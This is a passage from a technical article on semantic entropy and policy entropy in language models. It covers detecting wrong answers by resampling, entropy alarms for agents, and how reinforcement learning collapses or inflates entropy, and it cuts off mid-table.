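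Ten samples give a rough estimate of semantic entropy. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 35% of trials, and the estimated entropy will be zero. If the answer depends on a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of trials with full agreement to about 88%. A threshold for semantic entropy therefore depends on both the number of samples and the temperature.

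### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues designed their test to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D.

They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic. They withheld the source passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. For each question, they computed entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1 and graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1.

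Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for identifying wrong answers. Entropy calculated without grouping equivalent wordings scored 0.691. P(True), which shows the model its sampled answers and uses the probability it gives to the main answer being true, scored 0.698. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, though all the models were from 2023.

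Longer texts needed an extra step because a model rewriting a sentence in a biography may mention the person's family one time and their profession the next, which shows uncertainty about what to mention, not about the facts. The researchers therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers with the original claim. The discrete version of semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both alternatives, which relied on the model's own assessment of each claim.

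### Later versions and simpler alternatives

Sampling accounts for most of the computation in semantic entropy. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods on questions from Google searches and found that semantic entropy took only 3% to 8% more computation than entropy calculated from ungrouped samples, but roughly 20 to 35 times as much as P(True).

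Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, are small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a way to reduce the computation the signal requires while keeping its detection quality. The probes require access to the activations, which commercial providers generally don't offer. Because they learn to predict semantic entropy, they will presumably also miss the errors that it misses.

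Other variants score how closely pairs of answers agree, instead of sorting the answers into strict groups, and then combine the scores. Strict grouping treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as no more alike than "1998" and "2004". One variant treats the answers as points in a network and measures how strongly they are connected. Another compares the main answer with each of the samples.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. The table gives average AUROCs for four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on three sets of open-ended questions.

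| Method | Responses used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five samples | 0.761 |
| Best similarity-based variant | Five samples | 0.783 |
| Stated probabilities | One | 0.771 |
| Stated probabilities, averaged | Five samples | 0.825 |
| Stated confidence under differently worded prompts | Several | 0.826 |

To give stated probabilities, the model lists several candidate answers, including "none of the above", and assigns them probabilities that sum to 1. A single such response did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples. The comparison is not quite even, because each stated-confidence method graded its own answers, while the sampling methods all shared one set. But average accuracy was similar across the methods, so this probably doesn't explain the gap of about six points between semantic entropy and the best methods.

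Code is harder to group than short factual answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored lower than several other methods, including P(True), on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Programs that look different can do the same thing, and changing one character can alter what a program does, so a test of entailment between sentences probably isn't well suited to comparing them.

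### When every sample is wrong

If ten sampled answers mean the same thing, their semantic entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, such as repeating a common misconception learned from its training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

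In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. The second result follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. Their semantic entropy is about zero, and no correct answer can have less, so the best possible AUROC is close to 0.5. It falls below 0.5 when some correct answers have higher entropy.

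How much this matters depends on how common self-consistent errors are. On trivia, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.91 for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones. The overall AUROC would be about 0.87 if a tenth of the model's errors were self-consistent, and about 0.68 if half were. The errors that larger models eliminate are mainly inconsistent ones, so semantic entropy could become less useful as models improve. In Wang and Zhang's results, its average AUROC was lowest, at 0.717, for GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of their four models. But they suggest that GPT-5-mini's more varied wording may be responsible, and one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

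Other studies also find many confident errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that a significant proportion of hallucinations have high probability and low semantic entropy even when the model knows the correct answer. *HACK* (2025) finds such errors in Mistral models at temperature 1, and more at 0.5. The increase is expected because a lower temperature makes samples agree more often without making them more accurate.

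*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of confident errors by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten new samples. It also compared detectors on answers the model had given a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, close to guessing. The entropy of the next-token distribution did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. Even when one token has a probability of 0.95, how the model spreads the remaining 0.05 can carry some information that ten samples would probably miss. Token entropy may therefore be worth keeping alongside semantic entropy, although neither would be a reliable alarm for these errors by itself.

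A second model may be more useful than further samples from the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They trained a classifier on the activations of a second model as it read the first model's answer, then combined the classifier's score with the score from a similar classifier for the first model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the first model, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83, even though the classifiers were trained only on trivia. Unlike semantic entropy, this method needs examples of right and wrong answers for training.

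### A poor training signal

Zhang, Shi and colleagues criticise a different use of semantic entropy in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026). In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, a model produces a group of responses to each prompt and learns from how each response's reward compares with the group's average. Some developers use semantic entropy to give less weight to prompts whose responses disagree, on the theory that these prompts mostly add noise.

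One of the paper's objections is that semantic entropy doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. An even split between a correct solution and a nearly correct one has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as an even split between a correct solution and nonsense. The other is that semantic entropy doesn't account for rewards. If ten responses give ten different wrong answers, entropy is at its maximum of 3.32 bits, but every reward is the same and the model learns nothing. If five responses agree on the right answer and five on one wrong answer, entropy is only 1 bit, but the rewards differ as much as possible. Reducing the influence of uncertain prompts can therefore remove some of the most useful training examples.

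Despite the title, semantic entropy improved training in several of the paper's experiments. It raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on questions about stories from 66.2% to 71.8%, while the best proposed replacement reached 73.8%. So the paper mainly shows that there are better training signals than semantic entropy.

It is an even weaker argument against monitoring. A training signal should identify prompts that will produce useful updates, but an alarm has to identify likely failures. The paper's results support using semantic entropy as an alarm, since its rank correlation with the success rate was −0.73 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.44 on a harder set. Some of this correlation could arise because difficult problems tend to produce both varied answers and failures. The objection about seriousness does apply to monitoring, however, because an agent split between two spellings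 of a search query could get the same score as one split between saving a database and deleting it.

### Sampling an agent's next action

Resampling takes more compute for agents than for single answers because an agent's run has many steps. With ten samples at every step, a run of 50 steps needs 500 model responses instead of 50. Running the samples in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of responses. Actions can also have lasting effects, so a monitor can't send an email or place an order ten times to compare the results.

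The simplest solution is to sample several actions and execute only one. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated online-shopping business with 1,000 tools. At each step, the model proposed ten actions, and the harness executed the most common one. The method computed entropy from the votes for each tool. If the run failed, it went back to the step with the highest entropy, tried another of the proposed tools, and continued from there.

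With up to five attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 54% of tasks, compared with 29% for an ordinary agent that made one attempt. Most of the gain came from the retries, since the method completed only 32% of tasks when limited to one attempt. It decided when to retry by comparing the agent's final result with the correct one, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. The method also used 2.19 million input tokens per task with Qwen2.5-7B, about 11 times as many as the ordinary agent.

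The relation between entropy and mistakes at individual steps is more relevant to an alarm. Wei and colleagues measured this relation with a version of the method that computes entropy from Qwen2.5-7B's token probabilities instead of from votes.

| Entropy over tools | Steps | Wrong tool | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.64 | 365 | 184 | 50.7% |
| 0.64 to 1.28 | 116 | 79 | 68.1% |
| 1.28 to 1.92 | 67 | 52 | 77.6% |
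| 1.92 to 2.56 | 21 | 20 | 95.2% |
| 2.56 to 3.20 | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

High entropy is clearly associated with errors, but more than half of the errors came from steps in the lowest entropy range. An alarm set at 1.28 would catch 86 of the 349 errors (25%) and go off on 17 of the 235 correct steps (7%). About 83% of its alarms would be right, but only because this model chose the wrong tool on 60% of these steps. If an agent made errors on 5% of its steps and the 25% and 7% rates stayed the same, only about 15% of alarms would be right.

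Some of the "errors" may not be mistakes. The researchers counted any departure from a reference plan as an error, although they note that different tools can lead to the same correct result. For example, an agent fixing a bug might read the code or run the tests first. If its proposals split evenly between the two, the entropy is 1 bit even though either choice is fine. This resembles the problem with biographies, where the model was unsure which fact to mention next. Splitting the text into claims solved that problem, but there is no equally simple way to tell whether two actions would both lead to success.

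It is easier to tell whether two proposed calls are the same than whether two written answers are. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) groups calls that name the same function and have the same arguments, in any order. Two differently worded searches for the same information would still go into separate groups. Wei and colleagues count only the tool, so calls to the same tool count as agreement even when their arguments differ. Tool-call entropy also ignores arguments.

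A score for the current step can also miss uncertainty from an earlier one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two databases, and then always queries the one it chose. Once it has chosen, ten sampled proposals for the next action will all be the same query, so semantic entropy at that step is zero. Before the choice, the two queries were equally likely, so there was 1 bit of uncertainty. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) adds this inherited uncertainty to that of the current step. It estimates the inherited uncertainty by sampling several decisions at each step and measuring how far the chosen decision was from the others.

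On operating-system tasks and questions that required several searches, this method improved AUROC by 2.3 to 11 percentage points over methods that scored each step separately, including semantic entropy. The full method averages over several complete trajectories, which means running the task several times, so it would be safe only where repetition does no harm. A monitor could apply the same formula to a single trajectory, but the estimate would be less precise.

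Resampling is poorly suited to detecting deep loops, where nearly every proposal will be the same and semantic entropy will be as low as during confident progress. Disagreement might be more useful at the start of a loop. When *DeLoop* resampled actions at that point, most did not repeat the earlier call if the model could still see that call. If those actions also differed from one another, semantic entropy would have been high just as the loop began. To use this as a warning, developers would need to show that proposals disagree more at the start of loops than at ordinary steps.

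## How reinforcement learning lowers entropy

What counts as low entropy depends on the model's training. Developers usually train reasoning models and agents with reinforcement learning on tasks a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with unit tests. GRPO, the method introduced earlier, gives each response in a group an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training then makes the tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in responses with negative advantages less likely.

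Without countermeasures, policy entropy usually falls steeply during this training, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from training 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

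### Why rewards concentrate probability

Training changes the scores, or logits, that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Cui and colleagues show that a small update changes the entropy at one position by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

Here p is a token's probability before the update and Δz is the change in its logit. The covariance weights each token by p. When logits rise most for tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

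Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an update raises the first logit by 0.5. The average of log p is −0.500, the average of Δz is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the average of their product is 0.8 × (−0.223) × 0.5 = −0.089. The covariance is therefore

−0.089 − (−0.500 × 0.4) = 0.111

so the formula predicts that entropy will fall by about 0.11 nats. The exact calculation agrees. The update multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by e^0.5, which gives 6.6 to 1, or probabilities of 0.868 and 0.132. Entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.390 nats. If the update raised the second logit by 0.5 instead, entropy would rise by about 0.10 nats.

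Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that raising one token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), and raises entropy if it is below. In the example, e^(−H) is 0.61, which lies between the two probabilities. This threshold varies from position to position. A token with a probability of 0.3 is below it when one other token has the remaining 0.7, but far above it when a hundred other tokens share the 0.7 equally.

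Entropy falls systematically only if likely tokens tend to earn higher rewards than unlikely ones. If training rewarded both tokens in the example equally, the effects would cancel on average, because the model would sample the less likely token a quarter as often but each reward for it would move the logits four times as far. Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds in general, to a first approximation.

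Reinforcement learning lowers entropy when the answers a model already prefers earn higher rewards than its other answers. They usually do, because a competent model's preferred answers are more often right. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between an answer's probability and its reward stayed positive throughout training and was higher on easier problems. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that the falls in entropy also compound, because the model draws its next batch of practice attempts from a distribution that the last update narrowed.

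The formula predicts entropy changes well in practice. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) applied it to neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs. It predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The formula fails in one known case, in which *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models with random rewards unrelated to whether a response was correct. The covariance then averages zero, so entropy should stay constant, but it fell. The paper attributes the fall to clipping, a limit on how far training can change a token's probability, which the formula leaves out.

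### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve relating policy entropy H to accuracy R on validation problems:

R = −a e^H + b

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy would be 30% at an entropy of 0.69 nats, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is a ceiling that further training could not pass. The curve fitted all the models in the study, from four families, and Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve under three training algorithms. When fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

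According to this law, a model's accuracy is highest when its entropy is lowest. Low entropy doesn't make the model's current answers worse, but it stops the model from finding new solutions to learn from, so further training no longer improves its accuracy.

The law is weaker evidence that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be universal, since studies with other models or sources of training data have found different patterns.

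Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped and then hovered around that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the model trained without the bonus. This shows that accuracy can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. The result is consistent with the fitted curve, which covers only training without such interventions.

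The relationship also varied with the task. Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and 0.05 on AIME 2025. A fall in entropy alone was therefore not enough to tell whether the model had become better or worse at a given task.

### Overconfidence after collapse

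Entropy collapse can also make wrong answers harder to detect. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, the model generally gave correct responses higher probabilities. After GRPO, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Training that penalised entropy made this miscalibration worse, and training that rewarded entropy reduced it.

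If reinforcement learning lowers entropy equally in good and bad runs, a developer can lower the alarm threshold to match. A narrower gap in entropy between good and bad runs is a bigger problem, because every threshold will then miss more failures or cause more false alarms.

The entropy gap between correct and incorrect responses doesn't always close. Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of response to the same questions in 12 models. Average token entropy was higher for incorrect responses in all 12, and the confidence interval excluded equality in ten. The two exceptions were the models trained with GTPO, which pushed entropy close to zero. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding, but each comparison used only 40 to 57 questions, so the exceptions may only reflect imprecise estimates.

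Entropy collapse also affects methods that rely on repeated sampling. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that preserved more entropy, and found that ordinary GRPO left more problems that the model solved on every attempt or on none. When every attempt fails, the answers may agree because the model is repeating the same error, and semantic entropy can't distinguish that error from a correct answer.

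### Slowing the fall

Several remedies adjust the clipping limits. In a common setup, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops pushing it down at 0.8 times. A token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The DAPO method's Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that unlikely but successful tokens can gain more.

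In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Higher prevented collapse and increased entropy. Allowing probabilities to fall further, to 0.72 times their old value, produced the steepest collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same pattern mathematically, with the lower limit pushing entropy up and the upper limit pushing it down. The increase under Clip-Higher is a counterexample to the claim in *ENVS* that such training can't raise entropy without an explicit bonus, although *ENVS* is about the entropy of actions rather than tokens.

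The number format used in training can also lower entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16, a 16-bit format. The rounding makes the ratio of new to old probability too high on average, so successful tokens reach the ratio's upper limit early and unsuccessful ones reach its lower limit late. Both effects reduce entropy. Two teams using the same method and data could therefore end up with models whose normal entropy differs.

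Other remedies target the tokens that lower entropy most. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov ignores the updates for a small random selection of high-covariance tokens, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the verl training library, reports both methods' results on seven mathematics benchmarks. For a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. At 7 billion parameters, the gains were only about two points. Once entropy had levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov.

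Jin and colleagues concluded that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse, and proposed adjusting their weight in training. This is simpler than computing covariances, but it treats likely and unlikely tokens alike. Entropy fell when Wang, Xie and colleagues trained on only the likely tokens of successful responses, and rose when they trained on only the unlikely ones. Giving less weight to every token in successful responses therefore also weakens some of the updates that preserve variety.

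### Whether low entropy means a damaged model

In a direct test, Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used the same 8,000 problems throughout and ran each method once at each size. The table gives results for some of the 7-billion-parameter models on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Training method | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
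|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but on a single attempt its model still did almost as well as GRPO's and about twice as well as the untrained model. With 64 attempts per problem, however, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. An agent built on such a model might work well on most tasks but benefit less when the harness restarts it after a failure, because its new attempts would resemble the old ones.

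The worst failure came from Clip-Cov, a method designed to preserve entropy. Accuracy in its 7-billion-parameter run fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Responses ran to the token limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every response failed, all the responses in a group earned the same reward, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. The run shows that a method meant to prevent entropy collapse doesn't guarantee a working model. But this was one run, and Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, so the failure doesn't show that the method is generally unsafe.

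Low entropy during training can still do lasting harm. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on several tasks, including AppWorld, in which agents use simulated everyday apps. Algorithms that lost entropy early produced less accurate models than those that kept it steady. Differences in entropy that appeared only in the last few steps had little effect on accuracy. A model's final entropy is therefore a poor guide to how well it explored during training. A low value could mean that the model settled on a mediocre strategy early, or that it found a good one and then became confident in it.

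Verma's *What Broke & Why* includes examples of both harmful and productive low entropy. In the first version of a search agent, policy entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The agent's attempts at each question became more alike, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, and Verma warns that the reward in such a run can look flat but acceptable. Verma describes low entropy as "productive sharpening" in other runs, which trained a different kind of model with another algorithm.

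The fifth version of the search agent used Clip-Cov, and its entropy fell gradually from about 0.73 to 0.64. Verma reports that as entropy fell, accuracy rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. But each validation set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to roughly three more correct answers on one and two on the other. Verma estimates the margin of error at that size to be 16 points either way. The first version, which stalled, is more informative because the loss of variety explains why learning stopped, although it too is a single run.

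### Each model's normal level

The first version of Verma's agent started training with an entropy of 0.188, less than a third of the level the fifth version held. If a developer had set a low-entropy alarm at 0.3 to suit the fifth version, the first version's average entropy would have been below that threshold from the first training step, before any collapse. An absolute threshold doesn't carry over even between versions of one agent, so it is unlikely to carry over between models from different companies.

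A deployer can't easily work out the right entropy level from a description of the model either. Besides clipping limits and number formats, Jin and colleagues found that entropy depends on the variety of the training data and the number of updates per batch of responses. With the usual clipping limits, more updates per batch made entropy fall faster, while average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks improved by less than one percentage point. Commercial providers seldom publish such details and can change them when they update a model.

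One model may also have different normal entropy levels for different tasks. Jin and colleagues found that entropy on the text of the prompts fell more for mathematics, the subject of the training, than for other subjects. If the same is true of responses, a model will tend to have lower entropy on tasks like those it was trained on. A low-entropy alarm with a threshold set on unfamiliar tasks would then go off most often on the tasks the model does best.

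The deployer therefore has to measure each model's baseline entropy on tasks like those the model will do. *ENVS* did something similar for its interface agents. It sampled eight actions at temperature 1 from each of 54 states that the agents hadn't trained on, grouped the actions by type and approximate screen position, and computed the entropy of the groups. This method doesn't need log-probabilities, but eight samples per state give only a rough estimate.

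Even with an accurate baseline, a low-entropy alarm may miss loops. If a model's healthy output already has near-zero entropy, a loop can't lower it much further. A rise in entropy might be easier to notice in such a model, but Jin and colleagues' results suggest that some of its mistakes will be as confident as its correct answers.

### Lost variety and repetition

Entropy collapse reduces the variety across attempts at a task, whereas a loop is repetition within one attempt. A model could write the same correct 1,000-token solution every time without repeating a line within it. Conversely, the text loops that Pipis and colleagues studied began while the next-token distribution still looked fairly normal.

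Entropy collapse might still make loops more common. Sharpening a distribution through training has a similar effect to lowering the temperature, and reasoning models loop more at low temperatures. But a response that loops until it reaches the length limit earns no reward, so the same training should also teach the model to avoid loops. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the tasks and on how often the model loops during training.

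Yu and colleagues come closest to measuring both. In their failed Clip-Cov run, they tracked entropy during training and the sudden growth in response length. But they don't report whether the overlong responses were repetitive, and length alone doesn't show this, because a model can also run out of tokens by moving from one idea to another. Verma describes attempts becoming more alike, but doesn't report how many calls were repeated within each attempt.

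A better test would be to run checkpoints from before, during and after entropy collapse on the same agent tasks at the same temperature, and count the loops with a repeat counter. Developers often save such checkpoints already. If loops became more common as entropy fell, a model's low normal entropy would be a reason to watch it more closely, but a monitor still couldn't use that level to identify which runs were looping.

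## Agents that degenerate while entropy is high or steady

An agent's reasoning can become generic or repetitive while policy entropy stays level or rises, even though developers often treat steady entropy as a sign of healthy training. They do so because entropy collapse makes a model's attempts more alike.

### Templates in RAGEN

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on three simple games and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The games were choosing between two slot-machine arms, pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), and crossing a slippery frozen lake. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts from each of eight starting points.

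In the slot-machine game, an arm called Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while one called Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Before training, the model made varied guesses about what the two names implied. In the sample responses from step 150, it always says it will pick Dragon, in nearly the same words and without giving a reason. The researchers call this pattern the Echo Trap, because the model keeps reusing reasoning that earned a reward.

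This example is less worrying than it looks because Dragon has the higher average reward and the game never changes, so a model that has learned this doesn't need a new argument each time. In Sokoban the right move depends on the board, yet the model's reasoning still shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. A model trained to act without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles and the one that reasoned solved 21.5%, so the reasoning contributed little. Some responses also earned high rewards despite describing the game incorrectly.

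Wang and colleagues report that entropy and the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often became unstable before the average reward fell. The timing is clearest for the spread of rewards. In one Frozen Lake run, it dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In a Sokoban run, both fell near step 10, so the spread gave no advance warning.

The paper gives no comparable lead times for entropy, and it is inconsistent about which way entropy moves. Its introduction lists a drop in entropy as a sign of the Echo Trap, but its results associate collapsed reasoning with rapid rises or erratic changes. In a healthy run, entropy declined smoothly. A departure from that decline may therefore be a better sign of trouble than a high or low value.

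### When preventing collapse overshoots

Some remedies for entropy collapse can raise entropy too much. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with Clip-Higher, the raised clipping limit described earlier. Clip-Higher prevented collapse, but entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, entropy remained high and volatile, and accuracy levelled off. The researchers call this an entropy explosion.

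The high entropy didn't seem to make the model's reasoning more varied. At step 20, the words it used where it was most uncertain included "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly words like "so" and "let". Wu and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards rigid templates. The evidence is indirect, because fluent mathematical writing also uses "so" and "let" often, and the word counts don't show how varied the following steps were. Accuracy rose sharply during the early spike in entropy, so a rise was not by itself a sign of failure.

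Most of the growth in entropy came from responses with negative advantages. When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer that the model was likely to give, the lost probability spreads over the alternatives. GRPO produces many such updates on hard problems. For example, if two of eight responses are right, the other six have negative advantages.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Wu and colleagues subtracted a quantile of the group's rewards instead. When every reward is 0 or 1, the quantile is too. At their usual setting, the quantile is 0 if at most 60% of the responses are right. In the example, the two right responses then have positive advantages and the six wrong ones have advantages of zero. If more than 60% are right, the quantile is 1 and only the wrong responses affect the update. About 80% of all responses had an advantage of zero.

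This kept entropy steadier and raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024 from 39.7% to 48.2%. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 71.2% to 71.6%, so the extra entropy under Clip-Higher had not helped the model find more solutions. The benefit depends on the training method. When the researchers combined the quantile with KL-Cov, single-attempt accuracy on the same problems stayed at about 45%.

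### The eruption cycle

In agents, entropy can rise and fall repeatedly during training. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports this in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The agents did simulated household chores in AlfWorld, shopped in WebShop, or answered questions with a search engine.

Entropy falls at first because the model is learning the required format. Before training, it may understand a task but write tool calls that the harness can't run. The share of valid actions rises quickly in the early steps, as probability moves from many malformed responses to a smaller set of valid ones. Models already trained on agent transcripts had a very short first phase or none.

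Entropy then rises sharply, which Li and colleagues attribute to interference between similar trajectories. A correct and an incorrect shopping run may contain nearly the same searches and clicks, and the model's internal representations of the two overlap heavily. An update that makes the incorrect run less likely can therefore also make the correct one less likely.

The effect depends on each trajectory's gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that trajectory more likely. Suppose a correct trajectory has a gradient of length 1 and an advantage of +1, while an incorrect one has a gradient of length 2 and an advantage of −1. If s is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, one small update changes the log-probability of the correct trajectory in proportion to

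1 − 2s

With s = 0.3, the result is +0.4, so the correct trajectory becomes more likely. With s = 0.8, the result is −0.6, so the correct trajectory becomes less likely even though it earned the higher reward.

Similarity alone is not enough to lower a trajectory's probability. If both gradients had a length of 1, the change would be 1 − s, which is never negative. So the paper's proof that every trajectory in a group can lose probability assumes that incorrect trajectories have larger gradients. Measurements around one eruption in Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with this account. Just before the eruption, incorrect trajectories interfered more with the rest of the group than correct ones did, and afterwards the difference mostly disappeared.

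By this stage, valid trajectories are among the model's most likely outputs. When they lose probability, the distribution flattens and entropy rises, as the covariance formula from the previous section predicts.

The flatter distribution eventually ends the eruption because the model samples more varied trajectories. Their gradients overlap less, so training can reinforce the correct ones again. Entropy falls as the model concentrates on these, but the trajectories also become similar again, which creates the conditions for the next eruption.

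Li and colleagues describe these cycles as distinctive of agent training, since entropy in single-turn reasoning usually collapses and stays low. The mathematics runs with Clip-Higher show that entropy can also rise by a large amount without tools or multiple turns. But in those runs it surged once and then stayed high, rather than rising and falling repeatedly.

### Repetition during high entropy

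Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 trajectories at different points in training and found that two kinds of degenerate behaviour rose during eruptions. One was sentence duplication, measured as the share of sentences that appeared more than once in the same response. The other was hallucination, which in WebShop meant selecting product attributes that weren't on the page.

Repetition can therefore accompany high entropy in training, although text loops typically have low token entropy. The two findings are compatible because policy entropy is an average over many responses. If a tenth of the tokens belong to repeated sentences with an entropy of 0.05 nats and the rest average 1 nat, the overall average is about 0.9 nats, which hides the repetition. The paper doesn't report entropy separately for repetitive responses, so it is unclear whether a monitor on a single run would have measured low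 entropy in the repeated passages. A sentence can also appear twice without a loop, for example when an agent restates its instructions.

Duplication and hallucination often persisted after an entropy eruption had subsided. A response that repeats itself but still reaches the right answer earns a reward, so training reinforces the repetition too. Normal entropy at the end of training therefore doesn't rule out degenerate behaviour from an earlier eruption. In the worst case, a Llama-3.2-1B run on WebShop, the reward collapsed to zero after an eruption.

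To reduce the interference, the researchers trained a small classifier alongside the model to tell tokens in correct trajectories from tokens in incorrect ones, which encourages the model to represent the two kinds differently. Swings in entropy became smaller and sentence duplication fell. Averaged over three runs, success on WebShop rose from 67% to 77% for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 77.0% to 77.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is within the variation between runs. The results support the proposed cause but don't prove it, because learning to recognise correct trajectories could also help in other ways.

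### Template collapse and mutual information

Entropy can also stay high while an agent stops responding to its input. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues explain how this is possible with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is the input, meaning everything in the model's context before it reasons, and Z is the reasoning it writes. H(Z) is the total variety of reasoning across all inputs. Entropy monitors approximate H(Z|X), the variety that remains when the input is fixed. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much information the reasoning carries about the input.

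Combining high and low values of the two terms on the right gives four regimes.

| | High mutual information | Low mutual information |
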